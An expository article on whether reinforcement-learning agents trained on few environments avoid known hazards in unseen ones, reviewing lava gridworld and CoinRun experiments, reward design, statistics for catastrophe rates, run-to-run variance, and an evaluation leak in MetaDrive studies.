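# Catastrophe avoidance by reinforcement-learning agents trained on few environments

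## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what happens, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Most of this training happens in simulators, because mistakes there do little harm. For example, an agent might learn to cross small simulated rooms, each with a goal square and a lava square in different places. Over hundreds of rooms, it often walks into the lava, loses reward, and eventually stops doing so. The question is whether it will also avoid the lava in a room it has never seen, where it gets only one attempt.

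*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses lava in a gridworld (a world laid out in cells, like a chessboard) to represent real-world dangers. Lava in one cell represents a dog that runs into the road, and lava in the next cell represents a patch of ice. The lava matters because it is a danger the agent has met before and has had every chance to learn about.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) assumed that an agent trained on a limited number of environments will make mistakes in new ones, and asked, "can it avoid dangers that were already encountered during training?" This is much narrower than asking whether agents generalise, because the agent does not have to recognise unfamiliar kinds of hazard. Training and test environments share the same dangers, goals and rules, which Kenton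 and colleagues call the basic semantics, and differ only in their arrangement.

### Agents, values and policies

The usual model of such a world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in ($\mathcal{S}$), the actions available to the agent ($\mathcal{A}$), a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a function $R$ that assigns the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a lava room, the state consists of the positions of the agent, lava, goal and walls on the grid.

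An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to an ending. In the rooms of Kenton and colleagues, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal (reward +1), steps on the lava (reward −1), or has taken fifty steps without doing either (reward 0). The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Kenton and colleagues do not discount rewards, so every episode has a return of 1, −1 or 0. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its policy, and the action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

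Two algorithms recur throughout the literature on this question. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN), learns action-values. An agent that knew the best achievable values $Q^*$ could simply pick the highest-valued action in every state, and those values satisfy a consistency condition:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Q-learning turns the condition into a procedure. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards a target, which is the reward received plus the best estimate at the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes DQN as a combination of this procedure with a deep neural network. The network trains on random batches of stored past steps. The targets come from a copy of the network that is held fixed for a while at a time, so they do not change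 with every update. During training the agent sometimes acts at random to explore; at test time it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The network produces an estimate for any state, including those in rooms that were not in its training, and the procedure does not guarantee that those estimates are right. Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that taking a maximum over uncertain estimates creates a systematic bias, because it favours the ones that happen to be too high.

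Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It belongs to the policy-gradient family, whose basic recipe is to play some episodes, make the actions that preceded high returns more probable, and make the others less so. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

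where $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ the return from step $t$ onwards. Large updates of this kind can wreck a working policy, so PPO moves in small steps. As Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, explains, it steadies learning with a substitute objective that involves a value function, which means that a PPO agent carries value estimates as well as a policy.

Both algorithms treat danger as a negative reward. In a constrained MDP, each step instead yields a reward and a separate cost, and the agent looks for the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit that the designer sets. Because the limit applies to an average, if touching lava has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a limit of 0.01 permits a catastrophe in one episode out of a hundred. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a suite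 of small test environments from DeepMind, includes one with a stricter constraint. A robot that is not waterproof must keep its distance from the water above zero at every step, even while it is still learning.

### An environment as an initial state

Kenton and colleagues took their formal setup from *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018). The setup consists of one MDP, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R)$, and a probability distribution $\mathcal{P}_0$ over its initial states. The experimenter draws initial states from $\mathcal{P}_0$ and divides them into disjoint training and test sets. Training episodes start only from the training set, and test episodes only from the test set. During test episodes, the agent no longer learns from the rewards it receives. Such a test is usually called zero-shot.

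It may seem odd to call an initial state an environment. But the state lists everything in the room, the lava and the walls stay where they are, and the rules of movement are the same everywhere, so whoever fixes the starting state has fixed the room. Two rooms with lava in different corners are two starting points in one very large MDP, and no sequence of actions leads from the one into the other. In computer-generated games a number called a seed does the same job: the game builds the level from it, and in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues the level's number is precisely a seed that determines the initial state. (Researchers also use a seed to set the starting weights of the neural network. That one distinguishes training runs, and has nothing to do with levels.)

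The agent may not be able to see the whole initial state. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that it can, so the agent can identify its exact task from the initial state. In one of the two settings that Kenton and colleagues used, the agent initially sees only part of the map and has to move around to find the goal. The initial state still determines which room the agent is in, but the agent has to discover which one it is.

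The experimenter can then compare performance on the two sets of environments. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the generalisation gap as expected return on the training environments minus expected return on the test environments. They warn against using it alone, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero. Comparing catastrophes instead of reward gives a safety generalisation gap.

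### New arrangements and new dynamics

A new room can have a different layout from the old ones, or a more slippery floor. Kirk and colleagues cover both possibilities with the contextual MDP, in which a parameter called the context is set at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The context may influence the initial state, the transition rule, the reward or what the agent observes. In the lava rooms it influences only the initial state. In Kirk and colleagues' driving examples, a different location changes the initial state, and a different road surface changes the transitions. Transitions also vary in medicine, because patients respond differently to the same treatment. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) isolates changes in the transitions by varying physical properties such as gravity and friction while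 keeping the reward function fixed.

Changed dynamics are harder than changed layouts because they can make correct knowledge from training wrong. In a rearranged room, everything true that the agent has learned about lava remains true, so a mistake means that it failed to apply what it knew. On a slippery floor, a step that used to stop short of the lava may slide into it. One can remove the difference mathematically by counting friction as part of the state, so that every new environment is again a new initial state, but this doesn't help the agent much. If friction is invisible, the agent can only infer it from the effects of its own moves within a single episode.

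Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list initial states and transition dynamics as two of five places where a change can occur, and argue that robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to the others. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues change only the initial states, and their test rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. This is about the mildest version of the problem, so failure is hard to excuse. Even if an agent avoids catastrophes in these rooms, that is little evidence that it would avoid them on icy floors, where the transition dynamics are different.

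### Acceptable and unacceptable failures

Kenton and colleagues distinguish between two ways an agent can fail to reach the goal. They count a timeout, an episode that reaches the step limit with neither goal nor lava, as an acceptable failure, and stepping on the lava as an unacceptable one, a catastrophe. The reasoning is that a robot that stalls in a corridor wastes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a robot that drives into a person does harm it can't undo. This classification is an assumption about the setting, since few people would accept a timeout in which a car stopped dead on a motorway.

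The reward does not match this ranking very well. Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ and the lava with probability $p$. Under the rewards above, its expected return is $1-2p$, against 0 for standing still, so an agent that maximises return should choose this policy over standing still whenever $p$ is below one half. A policy that ends in the lava in one room out of ten has an expected return of 0.8. The conflict between maximising return and avoiding the lava arises in new rooms, where the agent's estimates may be wrong. It need not arise in a training room, because the agent can learn a route that reaches the goal every time.

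Catastrophes also differ in how soon they follow the action that causes them. In the lava rooms, the harm comes exactly one step after the bad action, and Kenton and colleagues call such a catastrophe local. A catastrophe is non-local when the harm comes later, as when an agent in a platform game jumps, cannot change course in mid-air, and lands in lava several steps after the jump.

### Why training environments are few

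Kenton and colleagues deliberately limit the number of lava rooms, which a program could easily generate by the thousand, to imitate domains where varied environments are hard to obtain. According to Jeen, configuring a simulator that faithfully replicates a real system can take an engineer months or years, even where the physics is well understood. Engineers can instead learn a simulator from recorded data, but it will be only approximately correct, and can be badly wrong in situations the data do not cover. Kirk and colleagues note that a company training a driving policy may have only certain cities or certain weather to train in. Even benchmarks that generate their levels automatically typically have orders of magnitude fewer training environments than standard supervised learning has data points, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022).

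In the workshop version of their paper, Kenton and colleagues say that wide exposure in training is often impractical because simulations may omit some real situations and may differ from reality in subtle ways. Their experiments address the first problem by withholding rooms from training, but not the second, because the same simulator produces both the training and test rooms.

Learning after deployment is a dangerous way for the agent to make up the shortfall, because to learn about lava from experience it has to step in some, which is the catastrophe it is meant to avoid. Kirk and colleagues add that current algorithms are often neither safe nor data-efficient enough to learn in the real world, and that in high-stakes uses every update to the agent would probably require another expensive round of verification.

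### Where the question came from

The lava example comes from a suite of gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. It tests for distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, always in the same room, and is then tested in a room where the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues specified that the agent does not train on many variants of the lava world. If it did, they wrote, the test room would be one more sample of a familiar kind, and crossing it would not require very strong generalisation. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this suite and states the problem in the same way.

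Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to worry about overfitting, in which a learner fits the particulars of its training data and does worse on new data. Researchers in supervised learning had long used separate test data to guard against it. Those in reinforcement learning commonly scored an agent on the same game it had trained on, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues observed in April 2018, the field's formal setup treats learning as continual and has no separate testing stage. Several groups introduced a split between training and testing that year. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts that the Sonic benchmark divided the levels of a commercial video game into training and test sets. In December, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) presented CoinRun, a platform game that generates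 its levels from seeds. The paper also describes a benchmark by Packer and colleagues that varies the internal parameters of six classic environments, an early test of changed dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on anywhere from ten to 10,000 levels, so small training sets were not new in 2019. Their mazes contained objects to avoid, but they scored agents by total reward, so collecting a good object could make up for hitting a bad one. Kenton and colleagues kept the split between training and test environments but counted catastrophes separately from reward, with training sets that ranged from a single room to a thousand. Their experiments tested the remark about many variants of the lava world.

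## How standard agents behaved on unseen levels

An agent trained in a single room generalises badly. DeepMind (2017) tested two algorithms in the gridworld with the lava lake and the bridge, and both did poorly once the bridge had moved. This is not very surprising, because a single room contains no evidence about which features will change. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training environments from 1 to 1,000 in a gridworld and from 10 to 200 in a version of CoinRun.

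The first version, a paper for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, covers only the gridworld and concludes that DQN can fail dangerously in new rooms even when it performs perfectly in training. The July 2019 version adds the CoinRun experiment, which uses PPO, and states the same conclusion about reinforcement-learning algorithms rather than DQN alone.

### The gridworld

Each room is a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent receives a picture of the room as a list of colour values. In the Full setting, the picture shows the whole room. In the Reveal setting, a black mask hides part of the room at first. The agent sees a three-by-three block of cells and uncovers the rest of the room as it moves.

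Kenton and colleagues trained every DQN agent for a million episodes, whatever the size of the training set, so even an agent with 1,000 training rooms attempted each one about a thousand times. The network was small, with three layers of 256, 256 and 512 units. The share of random steps fell to 5% during training but no further, so even a competent agent still occasionally stepped into the lava. They trained nine DQN agents from different random initialisations until performance on the training rooms had levelled off.

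The limit of fifty steps is generous for such a small grid, where any two cells would be at most eight moves apart without walls. An agent that times out has therefore probably got stuck. In Full, the agent sees the same picture whenever it stands in the same cell, and because it does not explore at test time, it always takes the same action there. If its moves always succeed, an agent that returns to a cell will repeat the same loop until the episode ends.

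The trained agents did much worse in new rooms. They never solved all of the test rooms, no matter how many rooms they had trained on, and Kenton and colleagues write that the failures often ended in the lava. Even with 1,000 training rooms, where it performed near-optimally, DQN did not reliably avoid catastrophes in unseen rooms.

The published rates appear only as curves on a plot, so any figures are approximate. For Reveal, the catastrophe axis is labelled from 0 to 9% and the solved axis from 25% to 75%. Most of the modified agents on the same plot had fewer catastrophes than plain DQN, so the DQN curve probably reaches the top of the catastrophe axis. This would put DQN's worst catastrophe rate at roughly one test room in ten. Since the agents were close to perfect on their training rooms, almost all of that rate is safety generalisation gap.

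Catastrophes could happen "often" and still be a minority of failures. An agent that solved half of the test rooms and walked into the lava in a tenth of them would time out in the remaining 40%, so four out of five of its failures would be timeouts, which are acceptable. Most failures were probably timeouts, at least for agents with few training rooms, which solved the fewest new ones. But even a few per cent is a very high rate for real catastrophes. A delivery robot that made twenty trips a day in new buildings, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe on each, would average one catastrophe a day.

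Agents solved more of the test rooms in Full than in Reveal, as one would expect, since in Full they could see the goal from the start. But Kenton and colleagues found similar catastrophe rates in the two settings. If the three-by-three view in Reveal is centred on the agent, it includes every cell the agent could step onto next, so the agent can see lava before walking into it. Reveal mainly hides the distant goal. The similar catastrophe rates fit the interpretation that the agents had the information they needed to avoid the lava but failed to use it.

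### How much of the gridworld 1,000 rooms cover

The interpretation depends partly on whether 1,000 rooms is a large or tiny share of the possible rooms. On a grid of 25 free cells, there are $25 \times 24 \times 23 = 13{,}800$ ways to place an agent, a lava cell and a goal, so 1,000 rooms would be about 7% of them. But the rooms also have walls, and neither version of the paper gives in its text the number of cells they occupy or whether they move from room to room. Walls inside the grid lower the count by taking up cells, but if they also move, the count could be far higher than 13,800.

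If the walls are the same everywhere, the result looks worse for DQN than the 7% suggests. Two rooms with the lava and the goal in the same places would differ only in where the agent starts, and an agent that wanders through one may well pass through the starting cell of the other. Without walls there are only $25 \times 24 = 600$ ways to place the lava and the goal, and a random thousand of the 13,800 rooms would include about four fifths of them. In most test rooms, the agent would therefore have already trained with the same layout from a different starting cell. An agent that still walked into the lava there would have learned very little beyond its usual routes.

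If the walls move, the thousand rooms may be a small sample of a much larger set, which would make failure easier to understand. The blog post by OATML (2019), the Oxford research group where most of the work took place, describes an agent that has to navigate the walls while it uncovers the map. This suggests that the walls are obstacles inside the room, not just a border around it, but it does not show whether they move.

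### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed the crates and every obstacle except lava, and left the agent with six actions: do nothing, move left, move right, jump, jump left and jump right. The agent sees the screen as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. As in the gridworld, falling into lava counts as a catastrophe, while running out of time, here after 1,000 steps, counts as an acceptable failure.

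Simplifying the game cut training to 10 million steps, from the 256 million that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used for the original. It also allowed a smaller network, a cut-down version of one of that paper's architectures. Kenton and colleagues trained agents on sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, whereas the fixed sets in the original experiments ranged from 100 to 16,000. The agents still had plenty of practice on each level. An episode of the original game lasts about 100 steps on average, and at that length 10 million steps would allow about 10,000 attempts at each of 10 levels, or 500 at each of 200.

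For each of the four training-set sizes, Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents from different random initialisations. They emphasise that perfect performance on a small number of training levels again did not ensure good results on unseen levels, either in the share solved or, more importantly, in the share that ended in the lava. They give no percentages for either measure in the text, but their plots show each of the five training runs, with the mean and a band of one standard deviation, which is more than they provide for the gridworld.

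Catastrophes in CoinRun are non-local because, according to OATML, an agent can take about five steps to land in the lava after it jumps. It therefore has to recognise a bad jump before take-off. In the gridworld, it only has to recognise a lava cell right next to it.

### The rewards differ between the two tasks

The two experiments also differ in a way that Kenton and colleagues do not discuss. In the gridworld, lava is worse for the agent than a timeout, whereas in their version of CoinRun both carry a penalty of 5.

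| Outcome | Gridworld | CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues | CoinRun, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or coin | +1 | +5 | a fixed positive reward |
| Lava | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| Timeout | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The original game does not separate lava from timeouts either, since the coin is its only source of reward. But the original experiments did not set out to measure safety, and for an experiment that treats timeouts as acceptable and lava as unacceptable, equal penalties are an odd choice. Let $s$ be the solved rate, $c$ the catastrophe rate and $t$ the timeout rate, with $s + c + t = 1$. The expected undiscounted returns are then

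$$J_{\text{grid}} = s - c, \qquad J_{\text{CoinRun}} = 5s - 5c - 5t = 10s - 5.$$

The second expression does not include the catastrophe rate. Suppose two CoinRun agents each solve 80% of the levels, and in the rest the first falls into the lava while the second stands still. Both would have an expected return of 3, so training would not favor the second agent. In the gridworld, the first agent would have a return of 0.6 and the second 0.8.

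PPO still has a reason to avoid lava in CoinRun, because an agent that has fallen in can no longer collect the coin, but it has no reason to stop when it is unsure. Suppose an agent stands before a gap. If it jumps, it reaches the coin with probability $p$ and otherwise lands in the lava. Jumping is worth $10p - 5$ and standing still is worth −5, so the agent should jump however small $p$ is. In the gridworld, it should refuse the same gamble when $p$ is below one half.

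Discounting would weaken this effect. The PPO settings include a "decay rate" of 0.999, which is probably the discount factor, although the paper describes its general setup as undiscounted. At that rate, a penalty of 5 that is 1,000 steps away counts as only about 1.8, so standing still becomes less bad than falling in. For a gap near the start of a level, the agent should then jump only if $p$ is above roughly one third, which is still a more reckless threshold than in the gridworld.

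The difference matters because Kenton and colleagues also compare how well simple modifications, such as ensembles, work in the two tasks. The modifications reduced catastrophes in the gridworld but did not help significantly in CoinRun. They suspect the delay between a jump and its consequences explains this, and they may well be right. But an agent could also be harder to make safe by averaging if its training gave it little or no reason to prefer a timeout to the lava. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the algorithm, the network and the kind of observation changed along with the delay and the reward. Retraining the CoinRun agents with a reward of 0 for timeouts would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the reward matters.

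### Limits and later evidence

Both worlds are toy environments with one kind of danger, and the networks are small even by 2019 standards. The results are good evidence that an agent can perform almost perfectly in training and still have catastrophes in new environments, since one clear example is enough to show this, but they are weak evidence of how often a larger agent would fail in a richer world. A five-by-five room looks easy to a person, who already knows that lava is dangerous wherever it appears. A small network that starts from random weights and receives a list of colour values has to learn this from its training rooms.

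The gridworld rates are also less certain than they look on the curves. They are means over nine training runs, reported without intervals, and the text does not give the number of test rooms. A reader therefore cannot tell whether all nine agents failed at similar rates or a few caused most of the catastrophes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a study of PPO agents trained under an explicit safety constraint, does report an interval. In Bullet Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the standard constrained agent had a catastrophe rate of 13.2%, and one with extra signals from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, had a rate of 12.7%. Each figure comes from six training runs of 200 episodes. The interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. Without such intervals, small differences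 between points on the gridworld curves deserve little weight.

There seems to be no published replication of either experiment. The closest later figures come from *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which tested constrained PPO agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps they had not trained on. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its total cost exceeded four times the permitted limit. Over five training runs with 20 test episodes each, the standard constrained agent had a catastrophe rate of 41% at the medium difficulty. At the hard difficulty, its rate was 33%, also over five runs. These figures are not comparable with the lava rates, because the definition of catastrophe, the algorithm and the task all differ. But they show that high catastrophe rates on unseen levels also occur outside small gridworlds and in agents trained with a safety constraint.

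In another test in *Seeing Before Colliding*, the standard constrained agent had a catastrophe rate of only 2% on unseen maps, but it made almost no forward progress.

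## Measuring a catastrophe rate on unseen environments

An agent that never moves has a catastrophe rate of zero in the lava rooms, but it also never reaches a goal, so a low catastrophe rate means little without the solved rate. The solved rate does not show how the agent fails. An agent that solves 90% of the levels may time out on the other 10% or fall into lava. The solved, timeout and catastrophe rates add up to 100%, so a test has to report at least two of them.

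Return cannot replace the solved rate and catastrophe rate, because agents with different catastrophe rates can have the same return. In the gridworld, the expected return is the solved rate minus the catastrophe rate. An agent that solves 95% of the levels and walks into the lava in the other 5% scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An agent that solves 90% and times out in the other 10% also scores 0.90. If walking into the lava stands for running someone over, the first agent does so on one trip in twenty, while the second never does.

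Averages can mislead in the same way on real benchmarks. In MetaDrive, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compared a standard constrained agent with a modified one at medium difficulty. The modified agent had a better mean return (−543 against −794) and a lower mean cost per episode (130 against 176), but a higher catastrophe rate (28% against 26%). Means and rates can disagree like this because a few very bad episodes can dominate a mean but count only once each in a rate.

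A catastrophe rate also depends on what the experimenter counts as a catastrophe. One step onto the lava is a catastrophe, whereas in MetaDrive the car drives on after a collision, and an episode counts as a catastrophe only if its total cost exceeds 100, four times the permitted limit. The same paper uses this threshold for a simulated car in Bullet Safety-Gym, where each step in contact with a hazard adds a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 500 steps. That car can therefore spend a fifth of an episode in contact with hazards without a catastrophe being counted. Counting every episode above the permitted limit would raise the standard agent's rate at medium difficulty in MetaDrive from 26% to 33%. Both thresholds are valid, but a car that hits even one pedestrian should not pass a safety test.

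### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent gets through $n$ randomly drawn test levels without a catastrophe. If its true catastrophe rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would all be clean only 5% of the time, so 1,000 deployments would include at least one catastrophe with 95% probability. The true rate may be much lower. But someone who considered every possible rate equally likely before seeing the 1,000 clean tests should still put the chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 episodes at about one half.

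The number of tests grows in proportion to the safety one wants to show, and it grows further if a single catastrophe turns up along the way:

| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Tests needed if all are clean | Tests needed if one ends in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

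An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail such a test. If its true catastrophe rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate allowed in the last row, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a catastrophe. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, makes the same point with the example of a car company. Suppose one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then deploy the car only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and to be reasonably confident of this, it has to test the car over at least that distance. Driving 100 million miles without a crash would give only about 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 300 million crash-free miles.

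Rates of several per cent, like those of DQN in the gridworld, take much less testing to measure. Testing in a thousand random rooms is enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. In a very small world, such as the five-by-five grid without walls, a tester could avoid statistics altogether by running all 13,800 arrangements.

The bounds also assume that the test levels come from the same distribution as the levels the agent will meet in use, so even 30,000 tests without a catastrophe give no bound on the catastrophe rate for floors more slippery than those tested.

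### Variation between training runs

A test without catastrophes is evidence only about the trained agent that was tested. Retraining the same algorithm on the same levels from different starting weights produces a different agent, whose catastrophe rate may be very different. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* gives catastrophe rates for ten standard constrained agents at MetaDrive's hard difficulty, all with the same algorithm, configuration and 50 test scenarios. The safest agent had a catastrophe in 14% of its episodes and the most dangerous in 60%.

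Most of the variance in the measured rates comes from differences between the agents rather than chance in the test episodes. If all ten agents had had the same true rate of 31.6%, their average, testing each on 50 episodes would have given measured rates with a standard deviation of at most about 6.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.2 points.

Let $K$ be the number of training runs, $m$ the number of test levels for each, $p$ the average catastrophe rate and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true rates between runs. If each run has its own random test levels, the variance of the average measured rate is roughly

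$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Km}.$$

Testing on more levels reduces only the second term. If $\tau$ is 10 points and there are three training runs, the standard error stays near 5.8 points even with a million test levels. In the MetaDrive case, the standard error of the average rate is 4.1 points when calculated from the differences between the ten runs, but only 2.1 points if the ten agents' 500 episodes are treated as independent trials.

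The number of training runs to test depends on the claim. A company that wants to deploy one particular agent should test that agent on as many levels as it can, and doesn't need to test agents from other runs. If it retrains the agent before release, it has to repeat the tests. But a claim that DQN is unsafe in new rooms, or that one training method is safer than another, is about the agents a method tends to produce, so it needs many runs as well as many levels. The nine DQN runs of Kenton and colleagues therefore matter as much as the number of their test rooms. Pooling runs also doesn't lower the upper bound on an individual agent's catastrophe rate. If five agents equally share 1,000 tests without a catastrophe, each has passed only 200, and the upper bound for any one of them is about 1.5%.

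### Test scenarios from the training pool

Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University wrote both of the 2026 papers that use MetaDrive. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June), they reported that a new training signal cut the catastrophe rate at medium difficulty from 41% to 26% on held-out scenarios. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September), they measured 26% without the signal and 28% with it. They also wrote that the scenarios in both evaluations came from the training pool.

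The signal comes from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. The simulator registers a cost only once the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming hoped CLIP could detect an impending collision earlier, so during training they used it to compare images of the road with sentences such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". In June they trained five agents with the signal and five without, and tested each for 20 episodes. The 95% interval for the change in the catastrophe rate ran from −26 to −5 points, and they described the result as their strongest evidence of generalisation.

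The scenarios overlapped because MetaDrive divides the requested seed by the number of scenarios in its pool and uses the remainder as the scenario number. The test seeds began at 10,000. With the default pool of 100 scenarios, seeds 10,000 to 10,019 selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were also available in training. Tetteh and Fleming discovered this before they published the June preprint. They described enlarging the pool to 10,000 scenarios and wrote that the test seeds now selected unseen ones. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero, so the seeds still selected scenarios 0 to 19. The remainder always falls inside the pool, so no pool size could have solved the problem without a separate pool for the tests.

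They had become suspicious because both kinds of agent had catastrophe rates of around 40%, and they presented the gap that appeared after the change as a sign that the correction had worked. This is a risky way to check an evaluation, because they were hoping for a gap and one could also have appeared by chance. Comparing the scenario numbers used in training and testing would have been a much better check.

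The June preprint attributes the 41% and 26% to the enlarged pool, but the September paper attributes them to the pool of 100. The size of the pool affects how many of the test scenarios the agents had already seen. They trained for a million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so they went through at least 1,000 episodes. If training drew the scenarios evenly, each scenario in a pool of 100 would have come up about ten times or more. In a pool of 10,000, only about a tenth of the test scenarios would have come up at all, provided that most episodes ran close to the limit. Most of the September test scenarios may therefore have been new to the agents in practice. Nobody can check this, because Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios the agents trained on.

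The leak alone doesn't explain why the improvement vanished. In the June evaluation, traffic was random and one simulator ran many episodes, so earlier episodes affected later ones. In September, Tetteh and Fleming held the traffic fixed, started a new simulator for every episode, ran 50 episodes per agent instead of 20, and tested newly trained agents. Any of these changes could have contributed.

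Neither the 41% nor the June figure of 33% for the hard difficulty is a catastrophe rate on unseen maps. At the end of training, these agents' average cost per episode was still above the limit at all three difficulties, with and without the CLIP signal. Unlike the agents in the lava rooms, they were still causing many collisions in the environments they had trained on, so their rates can't be used to estimate a safety generalisation gap.

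The September results for all three difficulties are mixed:

| Difficulty | Runs per method | Catastrophe rate, standard | Catastrophe rate, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points | Gap between two identically configured sets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | 6.8 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | 8.2 |

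To obtain the intervals, Tetteh and Fleming repeatedly sampled whole training runs with replacement and recalculated the difference each time. This accounts for variation between runs, but only crudely, since each method has just three runs. They note that for the easy difficulty, the interval excludes zero but the sample is too small for an exact test to confirm the increase.

The last column compares two sets of agents that turned out to have the same configuration. Tetteh and Fleming trained the second set to test an adjustment to the CLIP signal, then found that the adjustment had never taken effect. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by about 7 to 8 points, only because the agents came from different training runs. On the hard difficulty, the sets had four training seeds in common, and over those four runs they differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement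 in the table. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the improvement but can't estimate its size precisely. The evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion, given that results on the easy difficulty got worse by an even larger amount.

Some of the improvement may also come from agents that hardly drive. On the hard difficulty, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP signal had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without it, and these episodes were concentrated in two of the ten runs. The problem is more extreme in FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack with barriers, where none of 1,000 test episodes completed the first of seven stages. Average cost there was strongly correlated with distance travelled (0.98 across six methods), so the methods with the lowest average cost were largely the ones that moved least.

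The choice of comparison could reverse the FormulaOne result. Agents with the CLIP signal had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. Standard agents with matching settings had a rate of 2.5% over two runs, and those with different settings had a rate of 18.3% over three. The signal appears to triple the catastrophe rate compared with the first group and to halve it compared with the second.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested the idea behind the signal. In June they had illustrated it with a single FormulaOne episode in which CLIP's danger score rose several steps before the collision. In September they examined 360 episodes, over horizons from one to 40 steps before contact, and found that none of the CLIP scores rose beforehand and that on average they were slightly lower. To their credit, they published this three months after claiming the opposite. The case shows how easily such an evaluation can go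 wrong, even when the people running it are looking for leaks.

### Searching for failures

In random testing, most episodes use levels that a good agent handles easily. To focus testing where the agent is likely to fail, Uesato and colleagues train a second network to estimate $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from a starting condition $x$, such as the shape of a racetrack or, in the lava rooms, the whole layout.

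This network needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. One of their agents controls a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the arithmetic above, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more episodes than it was trained on.

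Uesato and colleagues therefore use failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. The network receives the starting condition and a description of the agent at that point, such as how far along its training was. This works if the same conditions are difficult for weak and strong versions of the agent. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of condition $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the fragility of agent version $\theta$. A version that fails a hundred times as often then provides examples for learning $g$ a hundred times as fast. An error in $h$ does no harm, because it doesn't change which conditions look most dangerous.

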